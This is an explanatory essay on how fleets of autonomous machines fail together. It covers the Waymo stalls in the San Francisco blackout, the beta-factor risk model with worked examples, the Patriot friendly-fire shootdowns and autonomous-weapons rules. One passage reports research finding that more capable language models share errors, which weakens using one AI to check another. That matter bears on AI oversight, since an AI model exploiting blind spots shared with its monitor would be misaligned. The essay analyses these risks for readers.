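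*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the state regulator, is the most detailed record of the disruption and repeats figures that Waymo had disclosed. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were operating in the outage area, and they made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, or about two per car. Several later accounts, including KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), reported these stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars. In 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars.

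Some of these stops delayed emergency crews. One Waymo blocked the road at the burning substation, and firefighters had to move it before more units could get through. Another stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. A third held up a fire engine on its way to a burning building. A stalled car also delayed a city bus or tram by 41 minutes.

Waymo's telephone line for emergency services became a second bottleneck. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Meanwhile, the 911 centre was handling about 40% more calls than on an average day. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take the cars off the road, he recalled in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

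Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 p.m., but the city received the most reports between 6 and 8 p.m. The agency warns that its records may be imprecise, because staff had more urgent work than logging robotaxis and the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout. It had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

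Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's failure during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is partly right, because the cars apparently behaved as Waymo had designed them to, but the design also contributed. Waymo's engineers had decided that a car could send a question to a human when it reached a dark traffic light, and had not provided enough people to handle the questions during a blackout.

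Waymo says it has since improved its staffing for major incidents, although at a hearing in March it would not say how many people it had added. It can also notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so the cars no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark traffic lights, as Jain explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This should shorten the queue for assistance considerably, but it also gives Waymo another way to change every car's behaviour at once, so a mistaken notice could affect the whole fleet.

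California's regulator has moved more slowly than China's. The state's Public Utilities Commission questioned Waymo in January, but Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) found that the company mostly repeated its earlier explanation. Waymo later released the three figures on cars and stops but kept the locations and durations confidential. San Francisco wants the state to publish that data and to require emergency plans that become stricter as a fleet grows. A 2024 law already required that, from 1 July 2026, companies let emergency workers reach a human within 30 seconds.

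### The same learned model in every machine

A blind spot in a learned model is harder to notice than a blackout or a lost connection, and a fleet's machines typically run identical copies of the model. If poor light and an unusual road layout cause an error in one copy, they will very probably cause it in the others. A company or a city might therefore buy robots from several makers, hoping that their models make different mistakes.

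Research on language models gives some reason to doubt this. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a task of screening job applications. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers, they would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

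Part of this agreement may come from the questions, since some wrong answers are tempting enough that two people who had never met might both choose them. But for a fleet, a scene that reliably misleads every model is a shared cause of failure, whether the fault lies in the models or in the scene.

Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated, because both are usually right. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues corrected for this and still found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. This makes it harder to rely on one AI model to catch another's errors.

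Shared errors can have a large effect on safety. If two models each misread 2% of scenes and their errors are independent, both will misread the same scene 0.04% of the time. If half of each model's errors are shared, the figure is about 1%, or 25 times as high. Engineers describe this overlap with the beta factor, the fraction of a machine's failures that come from causes it shares with other machines.

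Both studies tested language models, and their percentages can't be applied to robots, which also make mistakes about distance, force and balance. But robot models from different developers share some parts. OpenVLA and π0, two vision-language-action models released in 2024, both process camera images with SigLIP, an image model from Google. A weakness in SigLIP could affect robots from different makers. Researchers would have to test the robots themselves to find out whether such a weakness survives the rest of the training.

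### Machines that get in each other's way

The cases so far were common-cause failures. In a cascade, the machines need not share a flaw at all, only a space.

Some of this happened during the San Francisco blackout. The legal scholar Smith notes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that pictures showed some robotaxis blocking others. This makes the queue for remote assistance worse than the invented example suggests. If three cars are stuck in a line, helping the last one achieves nothing until the first has moved, so staff who take requests in order of arrival can waste much of their effort. The software would have to recognise which car to release first, which Smith suspects is difficult for systems that treat each car as independent. He says he is speculating about Waymo, but he has seen poor methods of sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and thinks they can cause longer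 delays than a shortage of staff would by itself.

Warehouses pack machines together much more tightly. The British online supermarket Ocado uses robots that run on a large grid of rails and lift crates of groceries from below. In July 2021 three of these robots collided in its warehouse at Erith, in London, and started a fire. Two years earlier, a fault in a battery charging unit had started a fire that destroyed Ocado's warehouse in Andover. Neither fire killed anyone. In both cases a local fault threatened hundreds of machines, because fire spreads to neighbouring robots whatever software they run.

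### Why the robotaxis stopped, and which fleets keep moving

In both robotaxi outages, the cars stopped and traffic jammed, and the authorities reported no deaths or injuries from the stopped cars. San Francisco's filing describes delays, although a 40-minute delay to an ambulance can be fatal.

The fleet in San Francisco was missing an answer from a human, and the one in Wuhan was probably missing a connection. Both stopped because their software could detect that something was missing and engineers had specified a stop for that situation. A flaw that the software can't detect wouldn't trigger such a stop, so these two cases don't show that fleets fail safely in general.

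Waymo's cars in Atlanta and Austin shared a fault that led them to drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing and stop signs extended. Waymo issued a recall and had installed new software on the entire fleet by November 2025. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that American road safety regulators later opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it. The fault caused no spectacular outage because the cars met the buses one at a time, on different streets and days. Correlated failures of this kind are easy to mistake for a series of isolated incidents.

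A moving machine can also do more harm than a hundred stationary ones. In Tallinn, a single delivery robot crossed a road against a red light and forced a bus to brake suddenly, which injured nine passengers. The maker, Starship Technologies, said that darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the robot, whose light sensor was not working properly (El Cronista, *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*). The sensor fault may have been unique to that robot, but other robots of the same design could presumably misread the same billboard.

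Drone shows are the clearest exception among robot fleets. In December 2024, several drones collided and fell during a Christmas show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. One struck a seven-year-old boy in the chest, and he needed heart surgery. The NTSB's preliminary report attributed the accident to errors in setting up the show, which left the drones out of line with their planned flight paths. The errors affected many drones at once, and some of them then collided.

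A drone can't simply stop when something goes wrong in flight, and neither could the 737 MAX. The F-22s avoided crashing because their shared fault disabled navigation and communications but left the pilots able to fly. Machines on the ground can usually stop, and stopping is usually safer than carrying on. The number of people hurt by a shared fault therefore depends heavily on whether the machines can detect it and whether they have somewhere safe to stop.

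## How much does failing together add to the risk?

Engineers at chemical plants and nuclear reactors studied shared faults long before robot fleets existed, because a shared fault can make a backup useless. For example, if a technician miscalibrates both pressure sensors on a tank, the second can't serve as a backup for the first. The usual tool for this problem, the beta-factor model, also gives a rough estimate of how likely a whole fleet is to fail at once.

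### The beta factor

The model divides a machine's failure rate into two parts. One part, λ₁, comes from causes that affect only that machine, and the other, λ₂, comes from causes it shares with the rest of its group. The beta factor is the shared fraction:

β = λ₂ / (λ₁ + λ₂)

With a beta factor of 5%, one failure in twenty has a shared cause, and in the model a shared cause makes every machine in the group fail at once. In *Common Cause Failures*, Rausand distinguishes the root cause, which explains why a machine failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. In a robotaxi accident, for example, the root cause could be a wrong speed limit in a map, and the coupling factor would be the update that gave every car the same map.

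IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, has a checklist of about 40 questions for estimating the beta factor. These include whether backups are physically separate, use different technology and have different maintenance staff. According to Rausand, the result is between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that determine when to act, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the valves or switches that carry out the action.

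Measured values can be higher. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas facilities. They estimated beta factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in the industry's handbook at the time. Fire dampers had the highest value. The facilities differed widely, and some had no shared failures in certain types of equipment.

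Even with good records, the beta factor depends on the formula used to calculate it. Among 346 transmitters that measured liquid levels in tanks, 54 had dangerous failures that no automatic check had caught. Thirteen of these failures belonged to three shared events, which affected nine, two and two transmitters. Dividing 13 by 54 gives 24%, but two other formulas that Hauge and colleagues tried on the same records gave 13% and 18%.

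All these figures are for hardware. The standard's checklist covers only "hardware-related" failures (IEC, 2010). A draft of the next edition keeps this restriction, although its worked examples include a two-legged nursing robot (IEC, 2025).

Software probably has a much higher beta factor, because identical copies contain identical defects. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis*, studied digital controls for nuclear plants. They had no operating data on shared software failures, so they adapted a table that analysts use to score a system on eight points, such as how similar its backups' inputs are. The hardware version of the table caps the beta factor at 30%. They raised the cap to 99.9% for software, and they expect shared failures to outnumber independent ones where the backups run the same code.

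However, machines that share a defect, such as the school-bus fault in Waymo's cars, don't always fail on the same day. The beta factor for simultaneous failures should therefore be lower than the share of failures that come from common defects. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of this beta factor for a robot fleet.

### An illustrative fleet of 10,000 robots

Suppose a company runs 10,000 identical robots, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous failure on any given day. On average, one robot fails each day. If the failures are independent, the daily number closely follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k failures is e⁻¹/k!. This gives a 37% chance of no failures, 37% of one and 18% of two. The chance of ten or more on the same day is about 1 in 9 million, so this would happen about once in 25,000 years.

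Now suppose the beta factor is 1%. Each robot still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, but a hundredth of that chance, or 1 in a million, now comes from a shared cause. Individual faults cause an average of 0.99 failures a day. The shared cause adds 0.01, because it has a 1 in a million chance of making all 10,000 robots fail, so the average is still one failure a day.

But all 10,000 robots now have a 1 in a million chance of failing together on any given day, or about 1 in 2,700 a year. The daily chance is nine times that of ten or more robots failing independently on the same day. At a beta factor of 10%, the top of the standard's range, the chance of the whole fleet failing together rises to about 1 in 270 a year. At 20%, the Norwegian value for fire dampers, it is about 1 in 140.

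These chances apply to each fleet separately. If a hundred companies ran such fleets on unrelated software, each with a beta factor of 1%, one of them would have a mass failure about once every 27 years.

### Why ordinary safety statistics miss this

In more than 99.9% of years, the fleet with the 1% beta factor would have no mass failure. Its records would show 0.99 failures a day, so it would look slightly safer than a fleet with no shared faults.

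Statisticians can put an upper limit on a failure rate even when nothing has failed. If n trials produce no failures, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". If the rate were exactly 3/n, n trials would produce three failures on average, and the chance of seeing none would be e⁻³, or about 5%.

Three failure-free days of the example fleet give 30,000 robot-days, enough to show that the individual failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 a day. A shared cause affects the whole fleet at once, so for shared failures the same period counts as only three trials. Showing that their rate is below 1 in a million a day would take 3 million failure-free days, or about 8,200 years. With ten times as many robots, the company could finish the test for individual failures in about seven hours, but the test for shared failures would still take 8,200 years. The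 software would also have to stay the same throughout, since any over-the-air update could introduce a new shared fault.

A larger fleet helps its operator find shared flaws that machines trigger one at a time, because more cars encounter more situations that can reveal a flaw, such as approaching a school bus. The larger size doesn't help when a trigger, such as a bad update, reaches every machine at once.

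The same problem affects the usual measure of robotaxi safety, incidents per million miles. Nakamura (2026), in *100 Robotaxis Froze on a Chinese Highway at the Same Time*, argues that regulators should also ask how many people a single fleet-wide failure could affect. If Waymo reached its target of a million rides a week, and each lasted 15 minutes, an average of about 1,500 rides would be under way at once. That number is useful, and a per-mile rate doesn't include it. Nakamura also claims that robotaxis are becoming "riskier per fleet", which is harder to establish from two mass stops in which nobody was reported hurt. Nakamura concedes that human drivers are involved in roughly 40,000 deaths a year in the United States, so the harm from even a badly handled mass stop is small by comparison.

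### Learning about shared faults without waiting

Engineers can't wait 8,200 years, so they need other evidence. They can start by listing everything the robots share (software, maps, clocks, servers, staff) and working out what each robot would do if any one of these failed.

They can then test the answers by fault injection, which means deliberately causing the fault, either in simulation or with a few robots in an empty yard. If the example fleet loses its network connection once a year, the yearly risk from this trigger is the chance that a lost connection makes the robots move dangerously. If 8,200 simulated disconnections produce no dangerous failure, the rule of three limits that chance to about 1 in 2,700. Operating the fleet for 8,200 years without a dangerous failure from this trigger would give the same limit, but the simulations take far less time.

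The result holds only for this one trigger, and only if the simulations are realistic. The simulations also have to differ from one another, because identical software in an identical scene usually does the same thing again. Engineers can't inject a fault they haven't thought of. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that testing had missed the F-22s' date-line problem, even though anyone could have foreseen the crossing.

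Near misses can expose some of these gaps. When Hauge and colleagues found a failure caused by a mistake in design, installation or maintenance, they asked whether it could have affected several components within a short time. If so, they recorded a "potential" common-cause failure, even if only one component had failed. They used these cases to find weaknesses, but didn't give them the same weight as real shared failures when estimating the beta factor.

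Robotaxi companies could treat mass stops in the same way. The stops in San Francisco and Wuhan happened a little over three months apart, so shared triggers occur much more often than once in thousands of years. It is uncertain how often such a trigger would make the cars drive dangerously instead of stopping.

### How much harm a failing fleet can do

The risk also depends on how much damage an autonomous system could do, if it failed, before a human operator could correct it. Scharre, who wrote his report at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, calls this damage potential.

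Damage potential depends on how hazardous the task and its surroundings are, and on how long a fault goes uncorrected. A self-driving car is more hazardous in a crowded street than on a closed track. If a machine waits for approval after each step, its operator can intervene before the next one. A supervised machine carries on until the operator has noticed the fault and worked out what to do, and a machine out of contact may carry on until its task is over. Supervision helps little if the machine acts faster than people can react. Scharre describes a passenger's ability to grab the wheel at highway speed in dense traffic as "merely the illusion of control". He adds that a weapon's damage potential also depends on how much ammunition it has and how far it can travel.

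Identical systems are likely to share a flaw, so Scharre also wants militaries to consider aggregate damage potential, the damage that all the systems of one type in operation at the same time could do if they began to fail. A simple formula, which is not his own, expresses the idea for robots:

maximum harm = machines affected × harm per machine per minute × minutes until correction

Suppose a failing robot in the example fleet injures one person per 1,000 minutes on average. If the operator stops all 10,000 robots after one minute, the formula gives 10,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 10 injuries. After 30 minutes, it gives 300. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw its faulty file, which at this rate would mean 780 injuries.

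The product is an upper bound because it assumes that every robot keeps causing harm at its initial rate the whole time. People run away or press emergency stops, and some robots hit a wall or fall over. A robot bolted to the floor can't reach people who have moved away. But the bound can fail if the harm spreads beyond the machines, for example if a collision starts a fire or stalled cars hold up an ambulance.

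If single and mass failures last equally long, shared causes leave the average number of injuries unchanged and only concentrate the injuries on fewer days. That can still be worse, since 300 casualties in half an hour could overwhelm a city's hospitals. But mass failures will probably last longer, because a supervisor may be able to stop one faulty robot within a minute, while the same staff would struggle to stop 10,000.

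Suppose the beta factor is 1%, meaning that shared causes account for 1% of each robot's failures, and that single failures last one minute and mass failures 30 minutes. Single failures then cause about 0.36 injuries a year. Mass failures cause about 0.11 a year when averaged over thousands of years, which is almost a quarter of all the injuries. With a beta factor of 10%, they cause more than three quarters.

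### What the model leaves out

In the beta-factor model, either one machine fails or all of them do. Real shared failures often affect only some of the machines. About a tenth of the Wuhan fleet reportedly stopped, and two of the three shared failures among the Norwegian transmitters affected just two devices each. Shorthill and colleagues explain that identical programs can receive different inputs or run under different conditions, so a trigger may reach only some of them.

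Another model assumes that a shared shock gives each robot a certain chance of failing. If a shock comes once every 100,000 days and each robot then has a 10% chance of failing, the shared failure rate per robot is still 1 in a million a day and the beta factor is still 1%. But the company should expect about 1,000 robots to fail together every 270 years, instead of all 10,000 every 2,700 years. It can't tell these two fleets apart from the beta factor alone. The more detailed alpha-factor model uses a separate fraction for each possible number of robots failing in one event, so it requires much more data.

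Rausand also criticises the model for holding a machine's total failure rate constant when the beta factor changes. If engineers remove some shared causes and lower the beta factor to match, the formula counts the failures they prevented as individual ones unless they also lower the total rate, which he says people often forget to do.

The greatest difficulty is choosing the beta factor. Engineers can count past failures for valves and detectors, but for a new robot they have to rely on checklists and expert judgement, and values from 0.5% to 20% all seem defensible. In the example, that range puts the chance of losing control of the whole fleet between 1 in 5,500 and 1 in 140 a year. Those figures also depend on the daily failure rate of 1 in 10,000, which was invented for the example.

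## Could autonomous weapons attack their own side?

A robotaxi that loses its connection can stop, usually without anyone getting hurt. If a missile defence battery stops while rockets are falling on a base, the people there lose their protection, so its designers can't treat stopping as safe. Scharre describes three rules that an uncrewed armed vehicle could follow after losing contact with its controllers. Under a "fail-safe" rule, it attacks only targets that a human has already approved. Under a "fail-dangerous" rule, it may also shoot back in self-defence, and under a "fail-deadly" rule, it continues to find and attack new targets. The fail-deadly rule keeps the vehicle useful when an enemy jams its radio, but nobody can then call it off if it starts attacking the wrong people.

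### The argument for mass fratricide

Fratricide is the military term for killing people on one's own side. In his 2016 report, Scharre warned of "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of autonomous weapons attack friendly forces. He uses "autonomous weapon" to mean one that selects and attacks targets by itself once a person has activated it. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person chooses or approves each target.

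He argues that weapons of the same type run identical software, so they all share any flaw in it. Soldiers make fatal mistakes too, but different people often judge the same situation differently, and he thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make the same mistake. A person who has to authorise every shot can also see that the first one went wrong and refuse the second. Without that person, a faulty weapon can keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. A flaw that makes one weapon misidentify friendly vehicles could therefore make all of them do so, across a whole front, before any commander works out what is happening. The cause might be a software error, something unexpected in the surroundings, or an enemy who has hacked the weapons or learned how to trick them.

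To isolate the effect of autonomy, Scharre compares two real and two hypothetical weapons that attack radars. All four could use the same sensor and targeting software.

| Weapon | Who chooses the radar | How long it can search | Harm if it misidentifies friendly radars |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, a homing missile | The crew, before launch | About 4.5 minutes | One wrong target, after which the crew can stop firing |
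| Harpy, a munition that circles and then dives | The weapon | More than 2.5 hours | One wrong target for each Harpy already in the air |
| Semi-autonomous drone (hypothetical) | A remote controller | Many hours | Probably one wrong target before the controller refuses the next |
| Fully autonomous drone (hypothetical) | The drone | 8 to 24 hours | As many wrong targets as it has missiles |

Suppose an army has 20 Harpies in the air when a fault makes them accept the army's own radars as targets. They can destroy at most 20 radars, because each Harpy can attack only once. Twenty fully autonomous drones with four missiles each and the same fault could destroy 80 targets. Twenty semi-autonomous drones would send their controllers 20 requests to attack, and the controllers might well approve a few before the first explosion alerted them to the error.

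This shows how bad a failure could be, but not how likely it is. A shared flaw causes a fleet-wide failure only if something triggers it in many machines at once, and the school-bus fault in Waymo's cars appeared in one car at a time. The risk may be greater for weapons, because friendly forces are nearby for most of a campaign and a fault in recognising them would soon be triggered. The assumption that soldiers react differently from one another is also weaker than it seems, since armies deliberately train them to react in the same way.

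### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot's computers classify whatever its radar detects and display the results as icons on a screen. The battery also sends aircraft a coded challenge, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. This exchange is called identification friend or foe (IFF).

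In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as the battery's own, and the identification friend or foe (IFF) check did not correct the error. The battery was in a semi-autonomous mode and needed its operator's permission to fire. The operator accepted the classification and authorized the shot, which killed both men in the Tornado.

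According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder and found that the Patriot crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within its procedures. British officials also pointed to the failure of the identification friend or foe (IFF) system. The Register (2004) adds that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft. These accounts are compatible if the procedures were poor.

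The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reached roughly that conclusion. The system for identifying friendly aircraft (IFF) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The Patriot batteries ran largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust the software, which would make sense in a heavy missile attack. Communication links were so weak that a battery could be "very much alone". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had also trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft.

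Human approval was a weak safeguard under these conditions because it was not an independent check. The icon the operator saw came from the misclassification he was supposed to catch. Scharre recounts that an Army investigation later criticised the whole Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". Human crews who are all taught the same habit can also fail in the same way.

After the Tornado's loss, the Army kept its Patriots on standby so that they couldn't fire automatically. On 2 April a battery picked up a false track of an incoming ballistic missile, probably caused by electromagnetic interference between radars. The operator switched the battery to ready to prepare for an engagement. He had forgotten, or didn't know, that it was in an automatic firing mode, and it fired an interceptor. The interceptor hit an American F/A-18 Hornet and killed the pilot. Investigators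 never established why it hit the jet, although its seeker may have locked on because the jet was nearby.

A day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy system and destroyed it, but nobody died.

The Patriots made 11 engagements in the campaign, nine against Iraqi missiles and two against friendly aircraft. Army investigators called that 18% share unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a theatre with about 60 Patriot batteries, and the Defense Science Board put the number of possible encounters in the millions. Multiplying sorties by batteries gives an upper limit of about 2.5 million, since no battery could see every flight. At that limit, two shootdowns would be an error rate of less than one in a million.

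A weapon with an error rate of 1 in 10,000 might seem safe in a test. Over the same 2.5 million encounters, it would have fired on 250 friendly aircraft, while Iraq launched only nine missiles that threatened the defended areas. Even a very accurate classifier can produce more false targets than real ones when almost everything in the sky is friendly.

The two shootdowns happened ten days apart, had different immediate causes and involved one battery each, so neither was a fleet-wide failure. But the IFF weakness affected many batteries and aircraft at once, which met one condition for mass fratricide. The crews failed to prevent the first mistaken shot but stopped after it. Scharre argues that a fully autonomous Patriot with nobody able to halt it could have repeated the Tornado error many times. This is plausible because the IFF fault persisted, but it remains a thought experiment.

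### The South African gun

In October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun fired out of control during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa, killing nine soldiers and injuring about 14 others. Early press reports cited a suspected computer fault, and the accident became a popular example of a robot turning on its operators.

Only one gun failed, and the cause is less clear than those reports implied. South African officials later attributed the accident to a mechanical failure, reportedly a sheared pin, but some outside engineers doubted that a mechanical fault fully explained it. If the officials were right, the accident was more like an ordinary equipment failure than a software error.

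The accident is better evidence of how little time a person has to stop such a weapon. Each of the two barrels on this type of gun fires about 550 shells a minute, so together they fire about 18 a second. If a supervisor with a hand on the switch took two seconds to react, the gun would fire about 36 shells in that time.

### Are such accidents inevitable?

The Hornet was lost partly because of a precaution against losing another Tornado. The sociologist Charles Perrow called accidents of this kind, in which small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, "normal accidents". He meant that in certain systems they are bound to happen eventually, even if they are rare.

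Perrow's theory applies to systems that are both complex, so that parts with no obvious connection can affect one another, and tightly coupled, so that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. His standard example, which Scharre retells, is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but somebody had left a valve closed, and a repair tag covered the light that would have revealed it. A pressure-release valve then opened and stuck, and its indicator failed as well. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one.

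Scharre thinks autonomous weapons would have both of Perrow's properties, complexity and tight coupling. He also thinks they would be exposed to enemies looking for inputs that make them fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. On this view, human approval matters even if humans are no better than software at recognising targets, because it loosens the coupling by putting a pause between one shot and the next.

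Researchers who study "high-reliability organisations" are more optimistic, because some organisations run complex, dangerous systems for decades with very few accidents, through intensive training and constant attention to near misses. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. After losing the *Thresher* in 1963, the Navy introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that checks the design, materials, construction and testing of submarines. By 2003 the Navy had lost one more submarine, the *Scorpion*, which was not SUBSAFE-certified.

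That record is hard to reconcile with any strong version of Perrow's theory. The weaker claim, that an accident will happen given enough time, fits almost any record, so it doesn't help a military decide much. The useful measure is the accident rate, which SUBSAFE evidently reduced a great deal.

Scharre replies that the Navy's submariners are an unusual community and that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents. He thinks it is effectively impossible to hold every military unit in every country to the same standard. An over-the-air update can also change a weapon's behaviour overnight, whereas a submarine's hull stays much the same between inspections. SUBSAFE shows that careful organisations can make dangerous machines much safer, but armies rushing cheap autonomous drones to the front are unlikely to resemble the Navy's submarine force.

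### Two automated forces reacting to each other

A weapon can also do harm by attacking a real enemy at the wrong moment. A commander can't send a Harpy on patrol, because launching one means deciding to attack. A reusable autonomous drone could patrol a tense border for hours, but Scharre warns that whoever sends it may be letting software decide whether to start a war. If both sides have such drones, the drones may react to each other's reactions.

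Suppose a drone fires one shot by mistake, and the machines on each side fire back 1.5 times as many shots as they just received. The tenth reply contains about 58 shots, and the two sides have by then fired a total of about 170. If each reply takes two seconds, the ten replies take 20 seconds. If an officer has to approve each reply and takes ten minutes, they take an hour and 40 minutes, which leaves time to telephone the other side. If the machines instead fired back half as many shots as they received, the exchange would die out. The factor of 1.5 acts like an excessive gain in a control loop, except that neither side's engineers can see the whole loop.

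The usual analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value in minutes. According to the regulators' report, a trading program took 20 minutes to make a very large sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-frequency trading programs reacted to the sale, and prices fell rapidly. This explanation is disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was at least significantly responsible for the imbalance in orders that helped cause the crash. Independent researchers think several causes combined.

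The analogy holds in some important respects. Competitors keep their algorithms secret from each other, so nobody can test how two systems will behave together. Opponents can exploit programs that behave predictably. Human supervisors were present in the market too, but they reacted too slowly to make a difference.

A similar failure in war would be worse because no outside body can halt two armies. Regulators responded to the crash with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when a price falls too fast, and American exchanges tripped more than 1,000 of them on one day in August 2015. Deaths in war would also be irreversible, whereas share prices regained most of their losses from the crash within the hour.

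In other ways, markets are more fragile than drone fleets. Trading programs deal with each other all day and can send thousands of orders a second at almost no cost. Drones have to fly to their targets, they carry few missiles, and the forces of two countries at peace mostly keep their distance. A runaway exchange of fire might therefore end quickly, and the greater danger would be the decisions leaders made afterwards. The flash crash supports the claim that competing automated systems can cause a sudden collapse that nobody intended, but it is poor evidence of how often weapons would do so.

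A Soviet false alarm in 1983 better illustrates the value of human delay. On 26 September, a new warning system reported five American nuclear missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, so he reported a malfunction. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody knows what the Soviet leadership would have done if he had reported an attack. The Patriot operator who approved the shot at the Tornado could also have doubted the machine but didn't, so a human in the loop may correct an error but won't always do so.

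### The case for autonomy

People also kill their own side and civilians, and automation can prevent some of those deaths. The Army developed C-RAM after the Patriot shootdowns, and American bases use it to shoot down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. It tracks friendly aircraft and automatically marks the sky around each one as a no-fire sector. Scharre thinks it does this more precisely and reliably than a human could. An operator still confirms each target before the system shoots, and the two checks can fail for different reasons.

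The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could reduce civilian casualties, partly because a machine has no need to shoot first to protect itself. Precision-guided bombs support a version of this argument, since they have greatly reduced the number of bombs that miss and hit something else.

Militaries also automate defensive weapons because a large salvo of missiles can arrive faster than people can approve shots. By 2016, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a supervised automatic mode. The Patriot, one of these weapons, engaged all nine of the Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. If it had waited for several independent human checks, it might have spared the Tornado but missed some of the missiles.

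However, most of these benefits come from help with aiming and identification, which an army can have while a person still decides whether to fire. During the Kosovo war in 1999, the crew of an American F-15E were steering a bomb towards a suspected radar when the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, they diverted the bomb into an empty field. They could do this because the weapon sent them pictures and accepted corrections. They wouldn't have had that chance with a weapon that was out of contact or defending against a hundred missiles at once.

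Both sides of this dispute can be right, because one is concerned with average deaths and the other with the worst case. Autonomous weapons could kill fewer friendly soldiers and civilians than human gunners do in an average year and still have a small chance of killing far more in a single afternoon. A good average record is weak evidence against such a failure, because 10,000 robots can run for years without revealing a fault they all share.

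### Weapons and rules in 2026

Weapons with autonomous functions have raised concern in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to a Reuters report cited in Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. These weapons differ widely in how much they do without a person. In Ukraine, many partly autonomous attack drones lock onto a target that a pilot has picked, then steer themselves over the last stretch if jamming cuts the link. They are closer to a HARM anti-radar missile than to a drone that searches for its own targets. Outsiders can rarely verify how often any weapon operates with more autonomy than this.

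The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, sets the main American rules. Designers must let the people in charge of a weapon exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about when it uses force. A weapon must keep its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or request human input. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. If an update changes the algorithms so much that the weapon no longer matches what they approved, it needs a new review.

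These rules do not ban autonomous weapons. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that even the original 2012 version did not require a human in the loop. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, objects that the "appropriate" level of judgement is undefined and that officials can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive also exempts from that review supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other objects. A Patriot in automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption, although this kind of weapon has the best-documented record of killing friendly pilots.

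On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new version. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rushed update could endanger American and allied troops, and asked what would offset the risk if the new rules shortened testing or limited commanders' judgement.

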